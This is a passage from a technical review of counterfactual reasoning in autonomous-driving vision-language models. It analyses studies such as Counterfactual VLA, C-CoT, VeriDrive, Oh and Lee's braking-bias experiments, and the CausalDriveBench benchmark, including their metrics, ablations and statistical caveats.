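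Even that sixth depends on how the paths are scored. The model with optional checks had a higher average error across the six paths than the same model with checks switched off. A likely explanation is that writing a check makes the six paths differ more from each other. More variety tends to improve the best path even if it makes the typical one worse, but a car on the road cannot pick out the best path, because that requires knowing what the human driver did. In the supplement's test of sampling randomness, the best-of-six error fell as the developers raised randomness from a low to a moderate level, which fits this explanation. They attribute the drop partly to more frequent checking, which is hard to separate from the effect of more varied paths. A second round of training, on new drafts from the improved model, brought the average error down to 1.503 metres, level with the version trained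 without written checks.

Forcing the model to write a check gave the worst results, even on the best-of-six score. This fits the training data, in which written checks mostly followed bad drafts. A model that has learned that "Thinking" leads to a correction will tend to find something to correct. When checking wasn't forced, the first-round model wrote a check in only 14.8% of its responses, more often in scenes where its errors were large.

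The developers call their filter crucial, based on a comparison with a model that had written checks for every labelled scene. The filtered version had a slightly lower best-of-six error (0.671 against 0.681 metres, both with route information) but a slightly higher average error (1.457 against 1.419). The filter clearly saved computation, because the filtered version wrote a check in 22% of its responses instead of 67%. More counterfactual text did not reliably improve the plans. Doubling the weight of the text in training produced more checks but somewhat less accurate paths.

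The supplement also presents two failures. In one, the car is on a straight road in moderate traffic, and the draft keeps its speed and lane, as the human driver did. The check's reason for changing the draft is that the left lane looks less congested. The corrected timetable adds a lane change, and the path drifts into the next lane. In the other, the car is stationary behind a vehicle that has cut in. The human driver waited 4.5 seconds and then moved off. The draft waits 3.1 seconds, but the corrected plan waits the full 6.4 seconds, and the check's reason for the change is that the light is red. The check identified the wrong cause, because the wait was mainly due to the vehicle in front.

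In both failures the path followed the bad advice, which suggests that the corrected meta-actions had some influence. One of the showcased successes suggests otherwise, because the correction adds a left lane change before a curve but the path stays very close to that of the human driver, who kept the lane.

### C-CoT: choosing among nine options

A model can discuss alternatives and then plan a path that matches none of them. *C-CoT* (Tian, Lian and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by restricting the discussion to actions the car could carry out. The model considers accelerating, holding its speed or slowing down for the first second, and the same choices for the next two seconds, which gives nine combinations. It rates each combination as safe or unsafe, picks one, and then writes a path meant to carry it out.

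The training labels come from time to collision, which is the gap to another vehicle divided by the closing speed. A car travelling at 10 m/s towards a stationary vehicle 26 metres ahead has 2.6 seconds, which counts as unsafe because it is under the three-second threshold. The rule is simple and executable, but it leans towards caution because time to collision usually assumes constant speeds. A car braking smoothly to a stop behind a queue can fall below the threshold while in no danger.

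Tian and colleagues drew 2,496 examples from DeepAccident, a benchmark that reconstructs intersection crashes from official reports. They fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model on about 80% of these and kept the rest for validation. The fine-tuned model's paths collided in 3.52% of cases, compared with 5.03% for the base model. The base model had no driving-specific training, so the comparison mostly shows that fine-tuning helps.

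In an ablation, the fine-tuned model's collision rate was 3.69% without the counterfactual step and 3.52% with it. The validation set has about 500 examples, so if each contributed one path, the difference is roughly one collision. The step had a larger effect on what the model wrote. In scenes that ended in a crash, the share of dangerous situations it recognised rose from 70.8% to 81.6%, while its collision rate fell only from 8.92% to 8.64%.

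### VeriDrive: answers that a program can check

Counterfactual VLA writes its checks as free text that isn't linked to specific objects one could look up. Zhang, Shum and Breckon (2026) make this criticism in *VeriDrive* and replace the free text with a fixed record of six entries: the relevant objects, the human driver's meta-action, the objects' future positions, the outcome of an alternative plan, a revision of that plan, and the human driver's path.

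A language model fills in the record and a program verifies it. If the record mentions a pedestrian, the annotations must contain a pedestrian within one metre of the stated position. If it predicts a collision, the collision must also have been found by the rule checker, which identifies the object the path hit. Records that fail go to a stronger model for correction, and those that still fail are excluded from training. After correction, 96.4% of records matched the checker's outcomes, and 91.2% contained a revision that matched the human driver's action.

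This removes one serious problem, training a model on explanations that mention objects that are not there. But Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it does not make the explanations faithful. A record can pass every check, and the planner that learns from it can still ignore everything in it except the final path.

Retraining OmniDrive's Omni-Q planner on these records left its displacement error on nuScenes at 0.33 metres. The collision rate fell from 0.30% to 0.24%, and the share of paths crossing the road edge fell from 3.00% to 2.03%. Collisions are so rare here that the change amounts to a handful of scenes, but the improvement at the road edge is substantial. Not all of that improvement comes from counterfactuals, since a version trained only on the final path, with no intermediate entries, crossed the edge in 2.36% of cases.

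Adding the entries one at a time gives the best evidence in this group of studies that the counterfactual content has an effect. Adding the recorded futures of other road users to the path alone cut the displacement error from 0.391 to 0.383 metres. The checked outcome of the alternative plan then cut it to 0.347, and the revision cut it to 0.326. Collisions also fell at each step, from 0.36% to 0.24% overall. However, each step also adds text and supervision, and the revision entry effectively repeats the human driver's decision.

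In the same study, training with one alternative action per scene gave lower errors than training with two or four. This is unexpected if comparing actions is what helps, because more comparisons should then help more. However, the differences are small, and longer records may be harder to learn from.

Zhang and colleagues also report a score of 93.40 on a second benchmark, NAVSIM, where AutoVLA had scored 92.12 even with the best of six paths picked after the fact. NAVSIM simulates a single plan, with no replanning, against recorded traffic that does not react, although the paper describes the setting as closed-loop.

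### What a better score leaves open

All of these projects compare scores before and after adding counterfactual questions to training. A higher score could have one or more of four causes: the model may have learned what causes what, had more useful training data, benefited from doing more computation before choosing a path, or become more careful.

Extra data is the easiest alternative explanation to rule out, and Peng and colleagues used the right control, a version trained on the filtered scenes without the written checks. That version achieved about two-thirds of the gain over the meta-action model. A good part of the apparent benefit of counterfactual reasoning therefore comes from practising on scenes the model had got wrong.

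The effect of extra computation is harder to rule out. Each word a language model writes gives the network another pass over the scene, which could help whatever the words mean. Peng and colleagues trained one model to write an ordinary description of its reasoning for every scene. Its best-of-six error was 0.802 metres, worse than Counterfactual VLA's 0.765, even though it wrote more. This is not strong evidence that the counterfactual content helped, because the two models were trained on different data, and training on the filtered scenes without any checks was enough to reach 0.791.

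Greater caution can look like better judgement, because a car that slows more often will usually hit fewer things, whether or not it has identified the real hazards. Tian and colleagues note that their counterfactual step raises the proportion of scenes the model calls unsafe. On nuScenes, where most driving is straight ahead, a model can also lower its average error by steering less. However, caution doesn't explain all the results. With the counterfactual step, C-CoT's accuracy in safe scenes rose from 83.8% to 93.8%, though its accuracy over all scenes rose only from 83.5% to 85.8%. VeriDrive scored higher than AutoVLA for progress on NAVSIM, and one of Counterfactual VLA's corrections is to speed up through a green light.

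These methods add information about what to avoid, but they still train the model to match a single recorded drive. Counterfactual VLA and VeriDrive define the correct revision as whatever the human driver did, so a different but equally safe revision counts as wrong, much as it would under displacement error.

A more controlled comparison would train models on the same scenes and the same amount of text, varying only whether the text is true. One model would learn from the correct outcomes of the alternative plans, and another from outcomes shuffled between scenes, so that "this would hit the pedestrian" often appears where there is no pedestrian. If the second model drove as well as the first, the content of the counterfactuals could not be what improved the driving. If it drove clearly worse, that would be fairly good evidence that the content affects the plan, though the first model could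 still have learned that content as a set of familiar patterns.

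## What counterfactual training changes in the model's decisions

In a simpler comparison, Oh and Lee fine-tuned two versions of each of five small vision-language models on the same accident videos, one with counterfactual text and one without. Both versions describe a video and then choose "stop", "decelerate" or "keep" (hold the current speed), but the first also writes a counterfactual question and answer just before it decides. A typical question is whether a collision would have happened if the pedestrian had obeyed the signal. The versions trained on this text chose to stop more often and also braked more often when there was no need.

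### How the comparison works

The models have one to seven billion parameters. Each receives eight frames of dashcam video and fills in fields in a fixed order: whether there is an accident, whether the car with the camera is involved, what happens, what causes it, and the decision. The counterfactual goes between the cause and the decision. For normal driving, it is an imagined accident, such as one that would happen if the car suddenly stopped.

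A larger model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, wrote the reference answers for 8,005 clips. Human checkers found major errors or invented objects in 14 of 100 samples. The larger model also had its own counterfactual text as input when it chose each decision, which may favour the version that learns to write that text.

*Nexar Dashcam Collision Prediction Dataset and Challenge* (Moura, Zhu and Zvitia, 2025) describes one source of clips. Its test clips of collisions and near misses end between 0.5 and 1.5 seconds before the event, so a model has to predict it. Oh and Lee's test set may well be the same as Nexar's, since both contain 1,344 clips.

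### More correct stops, more false alarms

Oh and Lee's main measure is Pass@1, the share of single answers that are correct, which they report separately for each type of decision. Counterfactual training raised Qwen2.5-VL-3B's Pass@1 from 21.7% to 45.7% in cases where the correct decision was to stop, but lowered it from 59.3% to 45.1% where the correct decision was to keep speed. In the test set, that is about 81 more correct stops and 95 fewer correct decisions to keep speed. In a separate test on normal driving, false alarms (choosing "stop" or "decelerate") rose from 25% to 69%.

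After counterfactual training, correct stops rose by 5.8 to 24.0 percentage points across the five models, and correct "keep" decisions fell by 0.5 to 15.9 points. None of the models was good at the task. The right decision is "keep" in half the test clips, so always choosing it would score 50%. The ten versions of the models scored between about 42% and 53%.

Pass@16 is the chance that at least one of 16 sampled answers is correct. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B, it rose from 76.7% to 97.1% on clips that need a stop. Oh and Lee use this measure to find out which decisions a model can reach. A high score is little evidence of skill here, because random guessing among three decisions would score 99.8%. Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) make the general argument in *Beyond Pass@k*, and *INFUSER* (2026) leaves out pure multiple-choice tests for the same reason. The 76.7% does show how rarely the original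 version chose to stop, since in nearly a quarter of the clips that needed a stop, it would typically not choose one in 16 attempts.

A model can catch more accidents because it has become better at recognising them or because it needs less evidence before it reports one. Signal detection theory separates these. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) apply it to language models in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, using the hit rate $H$ and the false-alarm rate $F$:

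$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big(z(H) + z(F)\big).$$

Here $z$ converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve. Sensitivity, $d'$, is 0 when a model cannot tell the two kinds of case apart. The criterion, $c$, is lower when a model is more biased toward answering yes. The table applies the first formula to Oh and Lee's figures for judging whether a clip shows an accident, without and with counterfactual training.

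| Model | Accidents caught | False alarms | Sensitivity ($d'$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-1B | 47.5% → 60.3% | 35.6% → 49.4% | 0.31 → 0.28 |
| InternVL2-2B | 38.8% → 54.3% | 25.9% → 33.9% | 0.36 → 0.52 |
| InternVL2.5-1B | 53.1% → 56.1% | 34.1% → 36.8% | 0.49 → 0.49 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 60.9% → 75.6% | 50.6% → 67.4% | 0.26 → 0.24 |
| VideoLLaMA2-7B | 47.9% → 72.3% | 46.7% → 71.3% | 0.03 → 0.03 |

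Four of the five models became more likely to report an accident but no better at recognising one. InternVL2-2B became better at recognising accidents, which makes it the exception to Oh and Lee's account.

All the sensitivities are low. A $d'$ of 0.26 means that, given one accident clip and one normal clip, the model would pick out the accident about 57% of the time. A specialised accident predictor in *Progressive Risk Estimation for Accident Anticipation* (2026) would be right about 90% of the time on Nexar's test clips, so the clips do contain the visual evidence. Vision-language models can learn to detect it, since *VLM-AutoDrive* (2026) reports that further training raised their accuracy on safety-critical driving events from near zero to a high level.

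The model answers the accident question before it writes any counterfactual text, so that text cannot have caused the shift in its answers. The shift must come either from changes that training made to the network or from the prompt, which differs between the two versions and includes an example of a counterfactual. Running each version with the other's prompt would help separate these explanations.

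### Perplexity and entropy

Oh and Lee also looked for evidence that the counterfactual text affects how a model arrives at its decision. Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a model. For a text of $T$ tokens it is

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})\Big),$$

where $x$ is the video and prompt. A perplexity of 4 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it had been choosing between four equally likely tokens. Both versions of each model read the same reference answers with the counterfactual part cut out. The counterfactual version had higher perplexity for all three decisions, and Oh and Lee conclude that it relies on the missing text to decide.

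A simpler explanation is that the counterfactual version has learned that a question follows the cause of the accident, so an answer that skips straight to the decision is in an unfamiliar format. The unfamiliar format would raise the answer's perplexity even if the counterfactual had no influence on the decision.

Policy entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. For a single choice between three equally likely decisions it is 1.10, and for a 90/5/5 split it is 0.39. Oh and Lee averaged it over all the tokens in each answer during a further round of training and found it consistently higher with counterfactuals, which they interpret as a move away from an excessive preference for "keep". But the average also covers the counterfactual question, which could raise it because such a question can be worded in many ways. They checked that longer answers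 were not the main cause of the difference, but not whether the content of the extra text was. Entropy at the decision word alone would be more informative.

### Does the shift survive reinforcement fine-tuning?

In reinforcement fine-tuning, a model writes several answers to the same prompt, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Oh and Lee fine-tuned two of the models this way. Making the correct decision counted for 40% of the score. Another 20% came from a safety term that rewarded correct stops and penalised missed ones, with no equivalent penalty for needless stops.

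The differences remained with the standard algorithm, GRPO. Qwen2.5-VL-3B chose "stop" correctly in 41.9% of cases with counterfactual training and 17.9% without. For "keep", the figures were 42.4% and 65.8%, a wider gap than before. When Oh and Lee removed the safety term from the scoring, the gap in correct stops shrank from 24.0 to 17.7 points, so the term accounted for only part of the shift.

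Oh and Lee argue that an artefact of the first round of training would have disappeared. Their argument is only moderately convincing, because the method penalises a model for moving far from its starting point, which tends to preserve its initial biases. They also used groups of only two answers, and when both receive the same score, the model learns nothing from comparing them.

### Steering less on ordinary roads

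The shift also appears outside accident videos. When Oh and Lee repeated the comparison on OmniDrive's data, the share of planned paths that moved at least 0.3 metres to one side fell from 8.85% to 3.07% across 5,119 scenes. In the 2,286 scenes where the human driver had moved at least that far, the share fell from 17.94% to 5.95%.

These percentages imply 296 fewer sideways manoeuvres, 274 of them in scenes where the human driver also made one. Counterfactual training therefore mostly removed manoeuvres that were probably needed. Oh and Lee's term for the change, "conservative", does not fit a car that fails to follow a bend.

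Steering less can still lower a planner's average error when most of the recorded scenes are straight. In an invented set of 75 straight scenes and 25 bends, a planner that never steers is perfect on the straights and 2 metres off on the bends, so its average error is 0.50 metres. A planner that is only 1 metre off on the bends but drifts by 0.4 metres on the straights has a worse average, 0.55 metres. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) reports a real case in which the planner VAD did well on the straight scenes in nuScenes but much worse on turns, a weakness hidden by the average.

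Oh and Lee suggest that this could account for some of the gains that earlier work credited to counterfactual reasoning. Wang and colleagues' results for their Omni-L model don't fit this explanation well. Compared with a version trained only to plan, the version that also learned from OmniDrive's questions had slightly lower displacement error (2.34 against 2.43 metres), fewer collisions (1.90% against 3.22%) and fewer paths crossing the road edge (3.29% against 3.90%). Straighter paths should cross the edge more often, and when Li and colleagues tested a rule of driving straight on at the current speed, 8.62% of paths did. However, OmniDrive's questions also cover scene description and other topics, so the counterfactual ones may not be responsible for the improvement.

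### Does hazard language trigger the braking?

A model trained on many sentences about collisions might brake whenever the text mentions one. Oh and Lee tested this by adding either hazard-related or safety-neutral text to clips of normal driving, where braking counts as a false alarm. The results are for Qwen2.5-VL-3B before reinforcement fine-tuning.

| Added text | False alarms without counterfactual training | False alarms with it |
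|---|---|---|
| None | 25.00% | 69.00% |
| About hazards | 33.25% | 72.25% |
| Safety-neutral | 28.25% | 78.75% |

The version without counterfactual training braked slightly more for hazard text than for neutral text. The counterfactual version braked less for hazard text, and after reinforcement fine-tuning the difference grew to between 10 and 14 points. This rules out the simplest language explanation, that alarming words make the model brake. It doesn't explain why the model brakes 69% of the time with no added text.

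The format of the training answers may explain the odd result. For a normal scene, the model learns to describe an imagined collision, and for an accident, it learns to describe how the accident could have been avoided. Neutral text might therefore lead it to describe a collision just before it decides. Nobody has tested this, and it wouldn't explain why the model is already more likely to report an accident in the first field.

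Oh and Lee conclude that counterfactual reasoning is a linguistic shortcut that teaches models "what to say" but not how to reason. In tests with masked objects and attention maps, they also found no sign that this reasoning directs a model towards the cause of an accident. The evidence for a shift towards braking is strong, at least in these models, but the injected-text result and the change in the first field make it less certain that language produces the shift.

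### Other explanations, and the value of caution

Both versions of each model were trained on the same clips, 63% of which call for "keep", so accident-heavy data alone cannot explain the difference between them. The many accidents in the data may still explain why the counterfactual text had this effect. The text adds descriptions of imagined crashes to normal clips, when otherwise only accident clips would describe a crash. Counterfactuals about routine choices, such as whether to change lane, might not make a model more likely to brake.

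Some false alarms may also be less serious than they look. Moura and colleagues explain that hard braking or sudden acceleration triggers Nexar's recordings, including the ones they classify as normal driving, so slowing down may have been sensible in some of these.

The shift was larger in the three- and seven-billion-parameter models than in the smaller ones, which eases the reasonable concern about the models' small size. Counterfactual VLA also has three billion parameters. It differs more in its training, since Peng and colleagues first trained it to plan on about 11.6 million clips, while Oh and Lee's models had 6,661. It can also change lane, steer or accelerate in response to a hazard, whereas a model with three decisions can be cautious only by braking. Oh and Lee acknowledge that their findings may not apply to specialised driving models.

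More than doubling the number of correct stops could be valuable even if the model is no better at recognising danger. Without counterfactual training, Qwen2.5-VL-3B missed nearly four in five situations that needed a stop. *FearCaut-Qwen* (Zhou, 2026), a study of earthquake damage, reports a similar trade-off. Adding an internal signal associated with fear to a seven-billion-parameter model raised the share of unsafe buildings it flagged from 27.0% to 75.7%, though the model became worse at telling unsafe buildings from safe ones. Zhou argues that a missed hazard can be far worse than an unnecessary inspection.

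Needless braking is riskier than a needless inspection, though. Moura and colleagues warn that sudden braking can create new dangers. Needless braking would also be far more common on the road than in a test where a quarter of the clips need a stop. If one situation in a thousand needed a stop and the error rates stayed the same, each extra correct stop would come with about 590 extra failures to keep speed.

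There are also more direct ways to make a model readier to act. Dong and colleagues did this for decisions about whether to use a tool, and found no significant change in sensitivity. Accuracy rose for models that had been too reluctant to use the tool and fell for those that had been too ready. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026), a study of hazard detection on construction sites, offers a suitable standard for deciding whether an intervention does more than shift a model's readiness to act. The intervention counts as an improvement only if it produces fewer false alarms than moving the original model's decision threshold to catch the same number of hazards. Of Oh and Lee's five models, only InternVL2-2B looks likely to meet this standard on the accident question.

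## Testing causal answers against planned trajectories

Oh and Lee's models mostly had to choose among three decisions. A driving plan has to specify a path, and a model that answers a causal question correctly might still plan the wrong path. Chembu and colleagues built CausalDriveBench to test both abilities. They asked ten driving VLAs and three general-purpose vision-language models causal questions about recorded street scenes, and also asked each model what path it would take if the scene were different. Most of the models did badly at both tasks, and the models that answered best were not the ones that planned best.

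### Active, dormant and distractor objects

In the main example, a car is approaching a junction with a green light. A pedestrian is waiting by the crossing, and another car is parked on the right. The green light is active because it is the reason the car is proceeding. The pedestrian is dormant, since they don't affect the car now but obviously would if they stepped out. The parked car is a distractor, which is in plain view but couldn't plausibly influence the moving car.

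An object counts as active if the car's speed, acceleration or heading would now be different had the object been absent for the past two seconds. It counts as dormant if it could become active within half a second through one movement of its own. For example, a pedestrian at the kerb is dormant if they are moving towards the road, but not if they are standing with their back to it. The rules exclude a door opening on a parked car, though many human drivers would allow for that. Every other visible road user is a distractor. Distractors are the subject of 46.8% of the questions, so a model that treats any large or close object as a cause should do badly.

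The labels come from a causal scene graph, a diagram with arrows from objects to the car. An arrow can mean that the object lets the car go, keeps it from going, or limits its speed or steering. Arrows between objects determine what else changes in an imagined scene. If a red light turns green, the vehicle waiting at it moves off too. If two vehicles are both braking for something out of view, removing one leaves the other braking. The answers also account for other objects that would have held the car back anyway.

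### One question at each level

Chembu and colleagues use Pearl's three levels and add a simpler one, discovery, in which the model only has to identify what is affecting the car. The association example below is an illustration based on their description of that type, and the other examples paraphrase benchmark questions.

| Level | Share of questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 17.0% | What is mainly allowing the car to turn left: the green light, a gap left by a tanker, a car behind giving way, or the empty crossing? |
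| Association | 25.6% | Is the truck on the parallel road the reason for what the car is doing now? |
| Intervention | 23.9% | If a person stepped onto the crossing as the car reached this point in its turn, would the car need to brake or steer? |
| Counterfactual | 33.5% | The car is going straight on. If the truck parked across the road had drifted half a lane towards the centre line, could the car have kept going without steering? |

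A question counts as counterfactual only if it depends on what the car actually did and its answer depends on the particular scene rather than on a general rule of driving. The truck question meets the second condition because its answer depends on how much room there is. It may not meet the first, since the images and the car's speed would probably be enough to answer it. Dormant objects have no counterfactual questions because they have not yet caused anything a model could reason back from.

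Five in six questions require a yes or no, and the rest offer four options. Random guessing would therefore score about 45.8%.

### How the answers and reference paths were made

Chembu and colleagues took 3,400 two-second samples from 850 nuScenes recordings and discarded 211 samples, mainly because they had no road users nearby. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, drew a causal graph for each remaining sample from the camera images, a map and the positions and speeds of the road users. Human reviewers then checked every graph and changed 46% of them. Their most common correction to an object's status was from cause to distractor, which they made 1,739 times, compared with 314 changes from distractor to cause. The model had labelled too many objects as causes, though the prompt may have contributed to this.

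To test the categories, two people independently labelled 50 samples. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.91 for distractors, 0.87 for active objects and 0.63 for dormant objects. The lower agreement on dormant objects suggests that even people find it hard to judge whether a pedestrian is about to step out.

The team then kept the 815 most varied samples, and a language model wrote 7,285 questions from their graphs. In a final audit, someone who had not reviewed the scene answered 365 questions without seeing the official answers and disagreed with three. That suggests an error rate of about 0.8%, probably below 2.4%. The questions seem sound, though answering a question about a dormant pedestrian is easier than deciding whether the pedestrian is dormant.

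The reference trajectories are less certain because no human drove them. For a question such as the one about the person on the crossing, a language model predicts where the other road users would be. It then plots the car's path one point at a time, and a program rejects any point that causes a collision, leaves the lane or requires an implausible change of speed. A final check removed 177 of the 1,177 paths, leaving 209 for interventions and 791 for counterfactuals.

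These checks make the paths physically possible, but a different response might be just as good. The program also limits changes in speed to 1.5 m/s per half-second, or 3 m/s². At that rate, a car travelling at 10 m/s needs almost 17 metres to stop. A model that planned a harder emergency stop could score worse even if the stop was sensible.

### Scores for 13 models

The table gives the share of questions answered correctly, the displacement error on the original scene and after an intervention, and two of the ratings that Chembu and colleagues gave the changed plans. A "good" plan differs meaningfully from the model's original plan in the direction the intervention calls for, but it isn't necessarily safe. Asterisks mark the general-purpose models.

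| Model | Correct answers | Error, original scene | Error, intervention | Plans rated good | Plans unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Reason-2* | 70.6% | 1.79 m | 3.46 m | 14.7% | – |
| ImpromptuVLA | 69.3% | 1.27 m | 5.69 m | 15.0% | 23.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B* | 66.0% | 3.68 m | 5.76 m | 14.9% | 24.5% |
| OpenREAD | 63.8% | 3.97 m | 4.34 m | 10.2% | 42.9% |
| InternVL-3.5-8B* | 62.9% | 7.71 m | 4.81 m | 16.0% | 22.2% |
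| ORION | 57.3% | 8.10 m | 7.88 m | 0.0% | 98.7% |
| UniDrive-VLA | 54.9% | 0.68 m | 2.90 m | 20.1% | 42.0% |
| RecogDrive | 54.3% | 1.19 m | 4.30 m | 3.9% | 89.0% |
| SafeAuto | 49.4% | 5.43 m | 4.53 m | – | – |
| WiseAD | 39.4% | 2.91 m | 1.97 m | 48.7% | 17.5% |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 36.9% | 1.31 m | 2.70 m | 16.8% | 34.0% |
| SimLingo | 34.0% | 4.65 m | 5.07 m | 3.4% | 80.4% |
| OmniDrive | 24.1% | 5.39 m | 4.51 m | 10.7% | 46.7% |

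Four models scored below the 45.8% expected from random guessing, so ignorance alone doesn't explain their results. One cause is that unreadable answers count as wrong. ORION scored 68.7% on yes/no questions but 0% on every purely multiple-choice question type, which Chembu and colleagues attribute to a failure to read its output. OmniDrive, which was trained on counterfactual questions, came last overall. It scored only 6.3% when choosing between four possible causes, where guessing would score 25%, so format problems or fixed habits probably contributed to its low total, along with poor reasoning.

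Two language models also graded the written reasoning from 0 to 2 on several qualities. All 13 models did worst at recognising conditions, such as when an object matters only if something else happens, and averaged 0.54 on this quality. ORION answered more than half of the questions correctly, but its reasoning averaged only 0.19 across all the qualities.

Accuracy was lowest at the association level (44.4%) and higher for interventions (60.2%) and counterfactuals (55.5%). This is unexpected if each level is harder than the last, but the levels have different types of question, so their averages are not directly comparable. Chembu and colleagues attribute the low association score to one type, the collider questions. A larger cause is probably the 1,267 questions about whether an eye-catching distractor explains the car's behaviour, which make up about two-thirds of the association level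 and had an average score of 40.7%.

### Collider questions and the habit of one answer

A collider is an effect with two independent causes. Suppose the car would slow for either a pedestrian on the crossing or a van pulling out of a side road. Someone who knows only that the car slowed might suspect either cause. Once they learn about the pedestrian, they have less reason to suspect the van. The collider questions test whether a model can reason this way.

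Some of the weakest models overall did best on the collider questions. SimLingo scored 72.5%, WiseAD 70.5% and Alpamayo-1.5 66.4%, while the two models with the highest overall scores, Cosmos-Reason-2 and ImpromptuVLA, got 28.9% and 26.9%. Chembu and colleagues attribute this to answer bias. They argue that the correct answer is frequently "no", so a model that tends to answer "no" scores well without understanding colliders.

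Fixed answering habits are a convincing explanation, but other results suggest that the habit was "yes". When a question asks whether removing a distractor would change the car's behaviour, the correct answer is "no" by design. A model that usually said "no" would do very well on these questions, yet SimLingo scored 24.0%, Alpamayo-1.5 37.9% and WiseAD 38.4%. ORION showed the opposite pattern, scoring 79.9% on distractor removal and 12.1% on colliders. Across all 13 models, scores on colliders and on the eye-catching distractors have a correlation of −0.89. Unreadable answers cannot explain this negative correlation, because they would lower both scores.

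If the weak models do tend to say "yes", most of the correct collider answers must also be "yes", which contradicts the published explanation. Counting each model's answers would show whether it favors "yes" or "no". Either way, this is a clear case of pattern matching, because the models that scored highest on a test of subtle causal reasoning were mostly repeating the same answer.

The same problem affects the interpretation of other scores. Eight of the ten driving models did better on active objects than on distractors, which Chembu and colleagues interpret as a learned tendency to treat whatever stands out as the cause. A tendency to answer "yes" would also produce some of this difference. Similarly, much of ORION's 68.7% on yes/no questions may come from answering "no". Guessing is too weak a baseline here, and the score for giving the same answer every time would be more informative.

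The benchmark contains a partial remedy. Some scenes include two identically worded questions, one about an active object and one about a distractor, so the correct answers are "yes" and "no". Giving credit only when a model gets both right would remove the advantage of either habit.

### Plans that freeze, swerve or stop

For the trajectory questions, the model receives the original camera images and a change described in words, such as a person stepping onto the crossing. It must output whether the car would need to react, and then the car's positions for the next few seconds. The images still show an empty crossing, so a model that keeps to its original path may have failed to account for the person, or it may give more weight to the images than to the text, which would often be desirable in real traffic.

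Chembu and colleagues describe three kinds of failure. Frozen planners hardly change their path. ORION's path stayed essentially the same in 98.7% of cases, RecogDrive's in 89.0% and SimLingo's in 80.4%. Other planners swerve wildly, which the team infers from their larger error after the change. The error was 4.5 times as large as on the original scene for ImpromptuVLA and 4.3 times as large for UniDrive-VLA. A third group seems to fall back on a short, generic path, such as slowing to a stop, whatever the question.

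The evidence for freezing is strong because it comes from comparing a model's own two paths. The evidence for swerving is much weaker because a model's error can grow even when its path stays the same. Suppose a model predicts, to within half a metre, that the car will hold 10 m/s past an empty crossing. When a pedestrian is added, the car in the reference path brakes at 2 m/s². If the model ignores the pedestrian, its average error, measured every half-second over three seconds, rises to around 3.8 metres, more than seven times the original. The model would appear to swerve wildly although its path had not changed. This happens in practice with RecogDrive, whose error ratio is 3.6 even though 89% of its plans were unchanged.

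The evidence for default stopping has a similar flaw. The evidence is that errors were smaller for counterfactual questions than for the original scene, but the counterfactual paths cover at most two seconds and the original paths cover three. A model that gets the car's speed wrong by 1 m/s has an average error of 1.75 metres over three seconds and 1.25 metres over two. The shorter period therefore accounts for much of the drop in error, even without default stopping.

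WiseAD is the exception in the table. It answered only 39.4% of the questions correctly, but 48.7% of its changed plans were good, more than twice the share of the next model. Its error also fell from 2.91 metres on the original scene to 1.97 after an intervention. Chembu and colleagues see this as the only case in which a planner adapted in proportion to the change.

That may be right, but the test lacks the control needed to show it. All 1,000 reference paths are for changes that should alter the car's behaviour, so a model that slowed down whenever it read the words "counterfactual scenario" could earn many good ratings. Cases where a distractor is removed would be an easy control to add, because the correct path is the one the human driver actually took and no synthetic path is needed. If WiseAD kept its original plan in those cases, the claim that it adapts would be far stronger.

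### Are answers and plans unrelated?

Chembu and colleagues conclude that language and action are statistically decoupled. Their main evidence is a correlation of −0.1 between a model's share of correct answers and its displacement error on the original scene. A useful link would make the correlation clearly negative, because better answers would go with smaller errors.

Thirteen models are too few to rule out a link. The 95% interval for this correlation runs from roughly −0.6 to 0.5, so the data are compatible with a fairly strong relationship in either direction. The comparison is also indirect. The questions are largely about what would happen if the scene changed, while the error measures how far the planned path is from a human's path in the original scene and does not measure crashes.

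The errors on the changed scenes are more relevant, and the published scores are enough to calculate how they correlate with answer scores. For interventions the correlation is about 0.3, which could easily be chance. For counterfactual questions it is about 0.67, with an interval from 0.2 to 0.9, so models that answered better tended to have larger errors. Part of this correlation comes from the general-purpose models, which answer well but have no training in planning paths. Without them it falls to 0.54 across ten models, which is no longer distinguishable from zero. Short, cautious paths may also happen to lie close to many of the reference paths.

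The share of good plans avoids some of the problems with displacement error. Its correlation with correct answers is about −0.1 across the 12 models that have both figures. Leaving out one model, WiseAD, changes the correlation to 0.2, so this is weak evidence of a relationship.

The three models that answered causal questions best produced good plans only about 15% of the time, so a high score on these questions does not guarantee a plan that responds to the change. A low score does not rule out such a plan either. Comparing models can't show whether any one model acts on its own answers, because the models also differ in how they produce a path. Some use a dedicated planning network, and others write out coordinates as text.

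A better analysis would compare the model's yes-or-no answer with its path for each question. The model gives both in the same response, so one could check whether the path changes more often when the answer implies that it should. That would measure something close to counterfactual consistency, except that the change is described in words rather than made in the scene. In a related published result, 57.4% of Alpamayo-1.5's responses to the trajectory questions were flagged for a mismatched answer, though some of its paths still moved in the right direction.

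### What driving training costs

The three general-purpose models scored 18 points higher on average than the driving models. Some driving models use older or smaller language models, which could explain much of the gap, so Chembu and colleagues compared four of them with a general-purpose model from the same family.

| Driving model | General-purpose model | Score before | Score after | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
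| OpenREAD | Qwen3-VL-8B | 66.0% | 63.8% | 2.3 points |
| RecogDrive | InternVL-3.5-8B | 62.9% | 54.3% | 8.7 points |
| UniDrive-VLA | Qwen3-VL-8B | 66.0% | 54.9% | 11.2 points |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | Cosmos-Reason-2 | 70.6% | 36.9% | 33.7 points |

The cleanest comparison is between the two models based on Qwen3-VL-8B. RecogDrive was built on InternVL3, but the version tested was a later one, so part of RecogDrive's apparent loss may come from the difference between versions. Even so, driving training clearly doesn't have to ruin a model's causal answers, although something did ruin Alpamayo's.

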